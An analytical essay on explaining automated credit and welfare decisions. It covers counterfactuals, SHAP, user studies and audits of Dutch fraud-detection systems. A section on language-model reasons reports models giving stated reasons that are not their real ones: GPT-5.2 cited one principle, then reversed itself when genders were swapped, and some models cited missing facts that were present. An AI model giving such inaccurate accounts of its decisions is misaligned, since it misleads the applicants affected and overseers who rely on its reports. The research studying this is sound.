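A program that looks for a counterfactual explanation starts from the applicant's data x and tries out changes until the decision flips. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe this as a search for the smallest such change. If δ is the change and t is the pass mark, the program has to

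minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≥ t

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change.

The refused loan applicant scored 490 and needs 110 more points. The program can first try changing one heading at a time. Income could add at most 40 points, time at her address 60 and credit use 40, so none of these is enough alone. Only a better record on missed payments, which could add 120, would be enough by itself. If the program may change several headings at once, it can also suggest improving the other three together, since full marks under them would add 140 points and bring her to 630.

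Both answers are true. The program's designer decides which change counts as smaller by choosing how many years at an address equal a thousand euros of income. The designer may also set the program to skip facts that applicants can't change, such as past payments. That makes sense for someone planning to reapply, but here it would hide the one heading that contains a mistake.

For a complex model, the program usually can't try every change, so it searches near the applicant's data until it finds a point with a different result. Günther and colleagues call this point a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked.

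### Dividing up a score with SHAP

SHAP, a feature attribution method from 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The players are the inputs, and SHAP shares out the difference between one person's score and the average score. It works in three steps:

1. For any set S of inputs, the program keeps the applicant's own values for those inputs, fills in the rest from other people's data and calculates the average score, v(S).
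2. It measures how much v changes when input j joins the set.
3. It averages that change over every order in which the inputs could join.

With d inputs, the SHAP value of input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes j. The factorial factor is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

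A hypothetical lender gives everyone 600 points, then deducts 80 from people who have missed payments and also use most of their available credit. Half its customers have missed payments, half use most of their credit, and the two conditions are independent. An applicant who meets both conditions scores 520.

| Inputs kept at her values | Average score v |
|---|---|
| None | 580 |
| Missed payments | 560 |
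| Credit use | 560 |
| Both | 520 |

If missed payments are included first, the average falls by 20 points, from 580 to 560. If they are included second, it falls by 40, from 560 to 520. The SHAP value of missed payments is the mean of these two changes, −30. Credit use also gets −30, so the two values account for the full drop from 580 to 520.

The arithmetic is exact, but an applicant could easily misread it. A clean payment record would gain her 80 points, not the 30 she might expect, because the deduction applies only to people with both problems.

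The loan scorecard avoids this problem because it is additive, so each heading contributes its points whatever the other headings contain. Günther and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on explanation cards that the SHAP value in an additive model is the input's own contribution, measured from the average. If the bank's average customer gets 200 points for missed payments and 140 for income, the applicant's SHAP values are −70 and +20. She also scored 120 points below the maximum for missed payments and 40 below the maximum for income. Her income therefore counts in her favour when measured from the average, but against her when measured from the maximum.

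### Methods that disagree, and people who choose between them

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared leading attribution methods, using measures based on interviews with data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two attributions. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and practitioners had no established way to choose between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

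The 2026 paper also partly defends the methods, on the grounds that many of them calculate different quantities and so need not agree. Similarly, a test score's distance from the maximum need not match its distance from the average. The paper proposes checking that two methods explain the same output and make the same comparison before treating a disagreement between them as a fault. Some disagreements are therefore not the methods' fault. However, this doesn't help an applicant who is told that her income counted in her favour but not what the bank compared it with.

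The freedom to choose also lets a company pick the explanation that suits it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines the effect of replacing exact ages with age ranges in data on people's incomes. Age sometimes moved by as much as 20 places in SHAP's ranking of inputs by importance. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. A company that wanted to hide how much age mattered could try different ranges and keep the ones that gave age the lowest rank.

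Developers can also build a model so that its explanations always look harmless. Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper cites research demonstrating this, and other research showing that auditors struggle to detect such tricks afterwards. Someone with access to the model can at least run several explanation methods and compare the results, but the applicant has only one letter, with an explanation from a method the company chose.

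### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

The most general objection applies even to honest companies. In the 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues ask what a person learns about the rule f from an explanation, beyond what the decision already shows. They start with all the rules the bank might be using. The refusal eliminates those that would have approved the applicant, and the explanation may eliminate more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining rules are, as a group, less complex than those left before the explanation.

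Complexity here means how well a group of rules can match random labels. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each imaginary applicant is approved or refused, the group's complexity is how closely its best rule can reproduce the results. If the rules still consistent with an explanation can match random results just as well as the rules that were possible before it, the explanation has revealed nothing substantial about how the bank treats other cases.

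Günther and colleagues prove that a weak counterfactual fails this test when the possible rules include every continuous function, or every decision tree of any depth. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Suppose an applicant learns that the bank refuses her with $4,000 in her account and would approve her with $14,000. Whatever the bank decides about any number of other people, some sufficiently flexible rule fits all those decisions and her two results. She therefore can't infer anything about how the bank would decide for anyone else, or even for her with $15,000.

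SHAP fails in the same way for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative when the trees' depth is limited, because a tree that must fit the explanation can then behave in fewer other ways. Strong counterfactuals are informative even for complex rules, since they guarantee the same result throughout a region, but practical programs don't provide that guarantee. The paper concludes that current methods could hardly be appropriate under the AI Act unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

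Günther and colleagues anticipate the reply that an explanation of one decision needs to explain only that decision. They answer that nobody can judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation, and that the methods themselves test the model on other data. This is a good answer for an applicant planning her next two years, but a weaker one for the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payments. She needs to know her score with those payments and her score without them. If the bank runs the model on both versions of her file, it can report both scores correctly, however complex the model is.

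The test is also very strict. Even an additive model can fail it if its components can be arbitrarily jagged, although SHAP gives the exact contribution of each of her inputs in that case. "Uninformative" here means that she can't generalise from the numbers, even though they may be correct.

### Making the advice safe to follow

The applicant with $4,000 in savings earns $50,000 a year. In the explanation cards paper, she reasons that a raise to $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year and reach $14,000 at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that her plan assumes the advice will still hold when she has extra savings and is two years older, and that a higher income can't hurt her application. She may also assume that people like her would receive similar advice.

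The authors turn each assumption into a condition that the bank can check. Raising her balance beyond the counterfactual can't lead to a rejection if f(x + λ) ≥ t for every further increase λ. The advice still holds after other changes if each input has a range, such as ages 31 to 36, and every combination of values within those ranges passes. They prove that a counterfactual with such ranges is informative as the 2025 paper defines it.

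An explanation card puts the results into plain language. In one example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks. The advice remains valid if she saves more, but only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, while a new job or another dependant might change the result. The card's advice also applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

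A card can also show that an explanation is of little use. The paper describes a model of heart disease in which the SHAP values for age rise with patients' ages, although making one patient older would lower the predicted risk. The influence of age was hidden in the values of other inputs. The paper's card for SHAP shows how far the prediction can differ from what the SHAP plot suggests, so a doctor can see when the plot is unreliable.

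Only someone with access to the model can work out these ranges, which may be too narrow to help. They also describe the model as it is today, so if the bank retrains it before the applicant turns 34, her card will be out of date unless the bank has promised to honour the old terms.

### Simple models and recorded reasons

A bank can avoid much of this trouble by using a model that needs no separate explanation method, such as the additive scorecard or a shallow decision tree. The explanation is the same calculation that produced the score, and the applicant can check it. The amount of accuracy the bank gives up varies from case to case. Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect most models to be additive, but they suggest that many may be close to additive for people with similar data.

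Organisations can also record their reasons at the time of the decision. For instance, software that applies written rules to benefit claims can log which rules led to a refusal, so nobody has to estimate the reasons afterwards.

An explanation can give a true reason and still be useless as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this with US public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to exclude it. A language model explains that the assets are too high. The family reduces its assets, reapplies and is refused again because of the home.

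This problem is common in rules with several separate grounds for refusal. Arunkumar V tested seven rule systems, three for US benefits and four for access to computer systems, by running through every possible combination of facts. In six of them, for at least 95 per cent of the refusals with two or more grounds, an applicant could not change the result by fixing only one. Real applicants may be distributed differently, so this figure does not measure the share of people who would get useless advice. The stated reasons are true, so checking their accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The reason codes that US lenders give when they refuse credit are also based on the assumption that a person can deal with one reason at a time.

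The obvious remedy is to give the person every ground for refusal, or at least tell them that there is more than one. This makes letters longer, and in access control it reveals more about the rules to an attacker. For someone applying for housing, the extra information is worth the longer letter.

### What people make of explanations

Accurate explanations help only if people read them correctly. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave nine people without training in machine learning three types of explanation for a decision about a credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but they seldom noticed when it couldn't answer a question the researchers asked, and they worked out an answer anyway. One participant saw that three inputs had negative SHAP values and concluded that "we need to increase them". Seven of the nine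 assumed that the inputs that changed in a counterfactual were the most important ones in the original decision.

The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each saw either SHAP values or curves showing how the score would change as one input changed, and answered ten questions. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation. People who received only the explanation recognised this for 28.7 per cent of those questions with SHAP and 16.4 per cent with the curves. With SHAP, they correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions that could be answered.

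Other participants first practised with a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation couldn't show and offered another that could. Later, without its help, they recognised 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about SHAP and 60.6 per cent of those about the curves. So people can learn to read explanations better in a few minutes, but these participants still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. A bank that sends customers SHAP values alone should expect many of them to draw the wrong conclusion.

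There is less evidence on contesting decisions. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* judged sample explanations of a bank's automated decisions inadequate for understanding a decision, checking that it was lawful or contesting it. They held this view both when the system's negative result was right and when it was wrong. Their judgement applies only to the samples they saw, and experts may want more detail than customers do.

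Counterfactual explanations and challenges to a decision also have different aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactuals have become the standard way to help people find changes that could alter future decisions, whereas someone who contests a bank's refusal argues that the refusal was wrong.

#### Trust that the model has not earned

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model. It predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam, which people must pass to practise law, and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

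The researchers showed eight of the model's predictions to 83 people in three groups. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's results and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

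People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other groups, and they trusted it more than the first group did. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group mentioned problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the groups that received more information.

This experiment is at least as much of a problem for documentation as for individual explanations. The developer's name, the size of the dataset and the overall accuracy are the sort of facts that a technical file contains. The researchers deliberately left out the feature importance scores that would have exposed the model. A counterfactual showing that one Black man would have passed if he had been a woman or a white man would also have exposed it. A good technical file would also report the model's performance for each group, but the reader would have to find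 those figures among the file's other contents.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognise an unfair model when it used a protected characteristic such as gender directly, but not when it discriminated indirectly by using a stand-in for one. Even when the bias was direct, participants who saw explanations made decisions that were less equal between men and women than those of participants who saw none.

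#### Spotting wrong answers

Other experiments test whether explanations help people notice that an AI system is mistaken. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a language model's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw no explanation, three saw different kinds of supporting text, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

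| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, even when it was wrong. The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, which can be calculated from the paper's other figures. The groups were so small that differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance, and people were judging exam answers, not decisions about themselves. But a bank's refusal letter is much like the argument for the answer, because it normally gives only the bank's side.

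*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose correctly 65.5 per cent of the time on their own and 72.3 per cent after seeing an AI system's suggestion and explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion.

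The refused loan applicant has an advantage over all these participants because she knows the facts of her own case. She can compare the bank's list of missed payments with her own bank statements, whereas someone judging an answer in physics has to rely on how convincing the explanation sounds.

### Reasons written by a language model

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applications, and these models can also write explanations of their decisions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in such explanations. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. For example, if a model compares two applicants for a nursing job and their ages influence its answer, an explanation that mentions only their personalities is incomplete.

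Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether stated reasons help predict what a model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models for judgements on matters such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, then changed one or two facts. Other models had to predict the new answer, first without the stated reasons and then with them. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

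gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the reasons and 79 per cent with them, the reasons remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own reasons were more useful than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, so they contain some information about how the model decides.

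The stated reasons can also mislead: in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason.

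The rate was about 6 to 9 per cent for the stronger models, with no clear improvement from one model to the next. Newer models have replaced them and may do better. At 7 per cent, about one rejected job applicant in fourteen would receive reasons that point the wrong way and would be unable to tell from the letter.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested whether models change their choice when given the information they listed as missing. Small open models had to choose between candidates, mostly films and people, and name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, such as the date of a director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. In one set of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the effect did not reappear in a second set. About a third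 of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

A language model can also explain another system's decisions. In the tests of rule systems, Arunkumar V counted an explanation as usable if changing the facts it named could reverse the refusal. For refusals with several grounds, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave usable explanations in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, and small open models in 23 to 70 per cent. With four or more grounds, the strongest group's average success rate fell to 84 per cent.

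Language models did much better at explaining refusals when they were given the recorded reasons. When Arunkumar V gave three small models the full list of grounds from the rule system, they succeeded in 95 per cent of cases on average, about as often as the strongest models working from the rules alone. One larger open model's success rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent when it had to explain the refusal without seeing the rules. A bank that wants a language model to write its letters therefore needs to give it the actual reasons.

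### Which purposes survive

Correcting wrong data is the use of explanations least affected by the criticisms, because the criticisms concern what people can learn about the model f, while a false entry is in the input x. The bank can show an applicant the missed payments on her record without SHAP or a counterfactual search. It should show her the whole file, since a method that picks out the most important entries might leave out the false one. Knowing how much an entry mattered is still helpful, and the bank can find out by running the model again without that entry.

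An applicant can also understand the decision to that extent, by learning which entries the bank used and what her score would have been with different ones. If the model is simple, she can go on to understand its rule, but if it is complex, she shouldn't expect to learn from a few numbers how it treats other cases.

A bank's advice on what a refused applicant should do is reliable only if the bank gives every ground for refusal, checks the range in which the advice holds and keeps the model unchanged until the applicant reapplies. Otherwise, she may save $10,000 over two years and be refused again, without having known of that risk.

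Explanations help an applicant contest a decision when she can point to a false fact or to a rule that the bank misapplied. They help her much less if she thinks the rule itself is unreasonable. They are poor at revealing discrimination, unless the model uses a protected characteristic directly and the bank chooses an explanation method that shows it. A duty to answer shows her respect by making the bank account to her personally, but an invented reason would give only the appearance of respect.

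The first premise of the argument for substitution is therefore partly right. Many explanations of complex models do less than is claimed for them, and some would do harm if people relied on them. But technical documentation is least useful for the purpose of explanation that best withstands these criticisms, because it doesn't contain her file.

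## Faults that show only across many decisions

An applicant who sees her credit file can find a stranger's missed payments listed there by mistake, but she can't tell from it whether the bank refuses people like her more often than others. The second premise of the argument for substitution is that the most serious faults belong to the system and can't be seen in a single case. If that is right, examining whole systems would do more good than putting the same effort into explaining individual decisions.

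### Two groups and one scorecard

A lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan, and the lender refuses 80 of them. In group B, 700 would repay, and the lender refuses 175 of them. The lender therefore refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 25 per cent in group B.

Suppose the gap comes from the points for time at the current address. People in group B move house more often, but for them a recent move has little to do with whether they repay. Everyone the lender refuses gets a letter with a true reason. One applicant might learn that she lost 60 points for her short time at her current address and would have passed with them. If she checks the dates the lender used, she will find that they are correct.

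Comparing refusal letters wouldn't help much. If everyone the lender had refused met, they would notice that most of them came from group B. But they wouldn't know which of them would have repaid, or how many people in each group had applied, since the people who got loans wouldn't be there.

Calculating the gap requires the decision, the group and the likelihood of repayment for every applicant, including the successful ones. The lender has the decisions and probably the applicants' ages, but often not their ethnicity. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so analysts usually use past loans instead, which include only people whom some lender once accepted. The developer can calculate the gap on those loans before it sells the scorecard, and a market surveillance authority can demand the same data.

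A developer can also miss the gap in good faith, by choosing a different measure:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 525 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 175 |
| Would not repay, refused | 80 | 275 |
| Would not repay, approved | 120 | 25 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 10% | 25% |
| Decisions that were right | 80% | 80% |

The scorecard is equally accurate in both groups, because in group B it identifies nearly everyone who wouldn't repay. A technical file that listed accuracy by group would therefore show the same correct figure for both. Documentation reveals this fault only if someone has calculated the right measure, so a legislator may prescribe which one to use, as New York City does in its bias audit law for hiring software.

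### The case against relying on individuals

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argue that data protection law is badly suited to such faults because it gives rights to individuals, whereas the harm typically arises from how systems classify or stigmatise groups. They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation may look like protection but give little, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use one. Online consent has a similar weakness, since people tick a box under a privacy policy they haven't read.

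They add that people often want a decision undone more than they want it explained. In the case that established the EU's "right to be forgotten", Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove a link to a page about a debt he had long since repaid, and he apparently did not care why the search engine ranked it so high.

Edwards and Veale would rather give regulators and non-governmental organisations the power to review a system's accuracy, bias and integrity as a whole. They also describe "model-centric" explanations, which are close to technical documentation and include performance figures for particular groups. But they doubt that giving everyone the same information can provide enough relevant detail on its own, and they accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a credit refusal. Their argument therefore supports putting more effort into oversight, but doesn't justify telling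 refused applicants nothing.

The usual reply is that individual complaints often alert investigators to these faults. How far each side is right depends on how such faults have been found in practice.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain why. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar difference between himself and his wife. New York State's financial regulator then investigated whether Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, was discriminating against women.

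According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the Department's staff reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using regression to compare women and men while holding other factors constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the Department found no violation of fair lending law.

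The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained. Each time, the bank could tell the Department which factors had led to the decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was on the mortgage. The law required the bank to give customers reasons only for a refusal, not for a low limit, and the Department thought that more openness towards the complainants could have prevented some of the confusion.

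An explanation could have immediately answered a wife's question about her own credit limit. It couldn't have cleared the bank of discrimination, because a bank that was biased against women might also have found something in each woman's credit history to justify its decision. The Department settled that suspicion with data on hundreds of thousands of other people. The documents played a smaller part, helping the Department establish that the bank had a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of its model, but only the results could show whether women fared worse.

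The regression can't detect errors in the credit files, because it takes them as given. If a stranger's missed payments were in the applicant's file, the regression would count them among her credit characteristics, and her refusal would look consistent. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission that 5 per cent of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. Averages can reveal faults that don't show in a single case, but they can also hide faults like these, and it's hard to see why the hidden ones should count as less serious for the people affected.

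### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked data from several public bodies, gave points for secret risk indicators, and flagged people for possible investigation if their points exceeded a threshold. The government used it only in what it regarded as problem districts. It didn't have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report on them.

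Several civil society organisations sued the government over SyRI. The government told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the court couldn't check this because the government kept the model and its indicators secret even from the judges. The government feared that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The judges saw a risk that SyRI linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and they couldn't assess whether the safeguards were adequate. They also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

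The government offered assurances of the kind found in a technical file. It said that it had assessed the privacy impact of the legislation and that an inspectorate had validated the models. The judges had no insight into the validation, and the same inspectorate could take part in SyRI projects. The judges ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life, partly because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough.

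The case ended without anyone finding out whether SyRI was biased. The judges refused to order the government to release the models, and said the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. The outcome gives Edwards and Veale some support, since four organisations won while the court declared two private individuals' claims inadmissible. But the secrecy kept people from defending themselves and the judges from examining the system, and the court objected to both.

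Similar profiling resurfaced after the judgment, according to *The Algorithm Addiction* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In the newsroom's *Automating Distrust*, a data protection officer describes the problem with searching for fraud only in poor areas: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". Every case officials find there may be genuine, and each person may get a true account of what she did wrong. The false impression that poor districts have more fraud arises because nobody looked for fraud elsewhere.

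### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated a risk score from 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, on average 1,000 a year. Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to an account on the Pulitzer Center's website.

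Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to examine such systems. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It also provided the list of inputs with their relative importance, its performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It later released the model itself when faced with possible court action.

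The documents alone showed that age was by far the most important input and that, by the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it hadn't used the script. The city also said that it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias. It is not obvious how the two statements fit together.

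To measure the bias, the journalists also needed data. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, then sent charts whose source code accidentally contained them, without names or postcodes. The journalists could now run two tests:

- They compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and everyone else. The share of parents above the high-risk threshold was 1.7 times what their numbers would suggest.
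- They made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everybody, and ran the model on both. With parenthood as the only difference, the factor for parents of one child was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common.

A poor command of Dutch had a much larger effect. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

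Each pair of scores in the second test is a counterfactual explanation for one person. If the city had shown a recipient her score with poor Dutch and with good Dutch, she would have learned that her language counted against her. The premise that nobody can see a system's faults in a single case is therefore too strong when a model uses a suspect characteristic directly. One case still wouldn't have shown how much more often the model flagged migrants. In practice, recipients received no explanation, and auditors found in 2021 that people couldn't even tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a *WIRED* article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished.

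The journalists never learned who in the training data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often, which is the question in the lender's case.

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model used only 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose scoring people can follow. It tested for bias and consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the whole project. Its members' comments had already persuaded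 the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, so information about a system's design can be useful to the people it affects.

When journalists asked Amsterdam for the documentation and code of its welfare fraud algorithm, the city sent them at once. But the journalists couldn't verify the city's bias tests without data on real applicants, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the journalists instead designed tests for the city to run on its own computers, and the city returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of them when it ran the tests again.

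For the original model, the totals gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants: share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants: share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate: share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants: share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The third row is the same kind of measure as the lender's 10 and 25 per cent, and on it non-Dutch applicants do much worse. In the last row, Dutch applicants do worse. The lender's figures reverse in the same way, since half of its refusals in group A are wrong but only 39 per cent of those in group B. When groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, a model generally can't be equal on all of these measures, so somebody has to decide which one matters. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden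 of needless investigations evenly.

The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. When it tried the corrected model on live applications in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city ended the experiment that November.

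Amsterdam is the best evidence for the second premise. An applicant could have received an exact account of her score and learned nothing about these gaps. But documentation would have been almost as inadequate. A technical file prepared carefully and honestly before the pilot would have recorded that the city had found a bias and largely removed it. Only the results of new decisions showed that the correction hadn't lasted.

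### Who raises the alarm

A complaint started the Apple Card inquiry. Amsterdam found the bias through its own tests, and auditors had criticised Rotterdam's model before the journalists published anything. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that inspectors found the Dutch probation service's software for predicting reoffending was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The service uses it in about 44,000 cases a year. The inspection was part of a wider review of government algorithms, which followed scandals over childcare benefits and student loans.

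The people who complain are also not a fair sample of the people a system harms. Most of the Apple Card complainants had good access to credit and complained because a low limit or a refusal surprised them. Someone who is used to refusals has less reason to be surprised, and so less reason to complain. A welfare recipient who doesn't know that a model flagged her can't complain about it, but an explanation would at least tell her that it had.

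Complaints also help only if somebody acts on them. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. People did raise the alarm, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists the authorities' failure to respond among the causes of the scandal. Edwards and Veale are right that individuals can't carry this burden alone. Regulators need the data to look for patterns, and a duty to do so whether or not anyone has complained.

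Once the pattern is found, the past decisions still have to be corrected. Suppose an authority discovers the lender's gap and orders the lender to correct its scorecard. The lender has already refused 450 people in group B, and nobody knows which 175 of them would have repaid. To remedy those refusals, the lender would have to run each old application through the new scorecard and tell each person what had changed in her case.

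## What documentation reveals in practice

An authority can order a lender to correct its scorecard only after finding the fault. The third premise of the argument for substitution is that documentation lets authorities find such faults, because it contains the necessary information and reaches someone who acts on it. Whether this is true depends on what developers write down and how carefully officials read it.

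The most relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. Developers of credit scorecards and similar systems don't have to produce Annex IV files until December 2027, and authorities will have to keep those files confidential. When Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) needed examples for *AIReg-Bench*, they found that little or no such documentation of real systems was public. The available evidence comes from documents that developers publish voluntarily or under other disclosure laws. It may make documentation look worse than it will be under the AI Act, because developers can leave anything out of a voluntary document but break the law if they omit a required item from an Annex IV file.

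### What developers publish by choice

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. Developers attach these cards to models they upload to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 per cent, had a card, but those models accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

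| Section | All cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few described how they had tested it or where it fails. Even among the sections on limitations, only 30 per cent discussed weaknesses in the data, or about 5 per cent of all model cards. Test results were usually averages over a whole dataset, so a reader couldn't see whether the model did badly for a particular group.

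Lack of time hardly explains these gaps. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. But an outsider can only document what the developer has already revealed, and the developer may never have tested the model on different groups.

These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 newer cards and found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 per cent listed unsuitable uses, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, which a bank would need to know about before explaining a result to a customer. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't show how much ordinary practice has improved since 2022.

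Hugging Face hosts the work of enthusiasts as well as companies, and enthusiasts have little reason to write a thorough card. The largest AI companies have the staff to do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company might disclose about its main general-purpose model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

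The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. They usually published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test material overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than in use, so without this information, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

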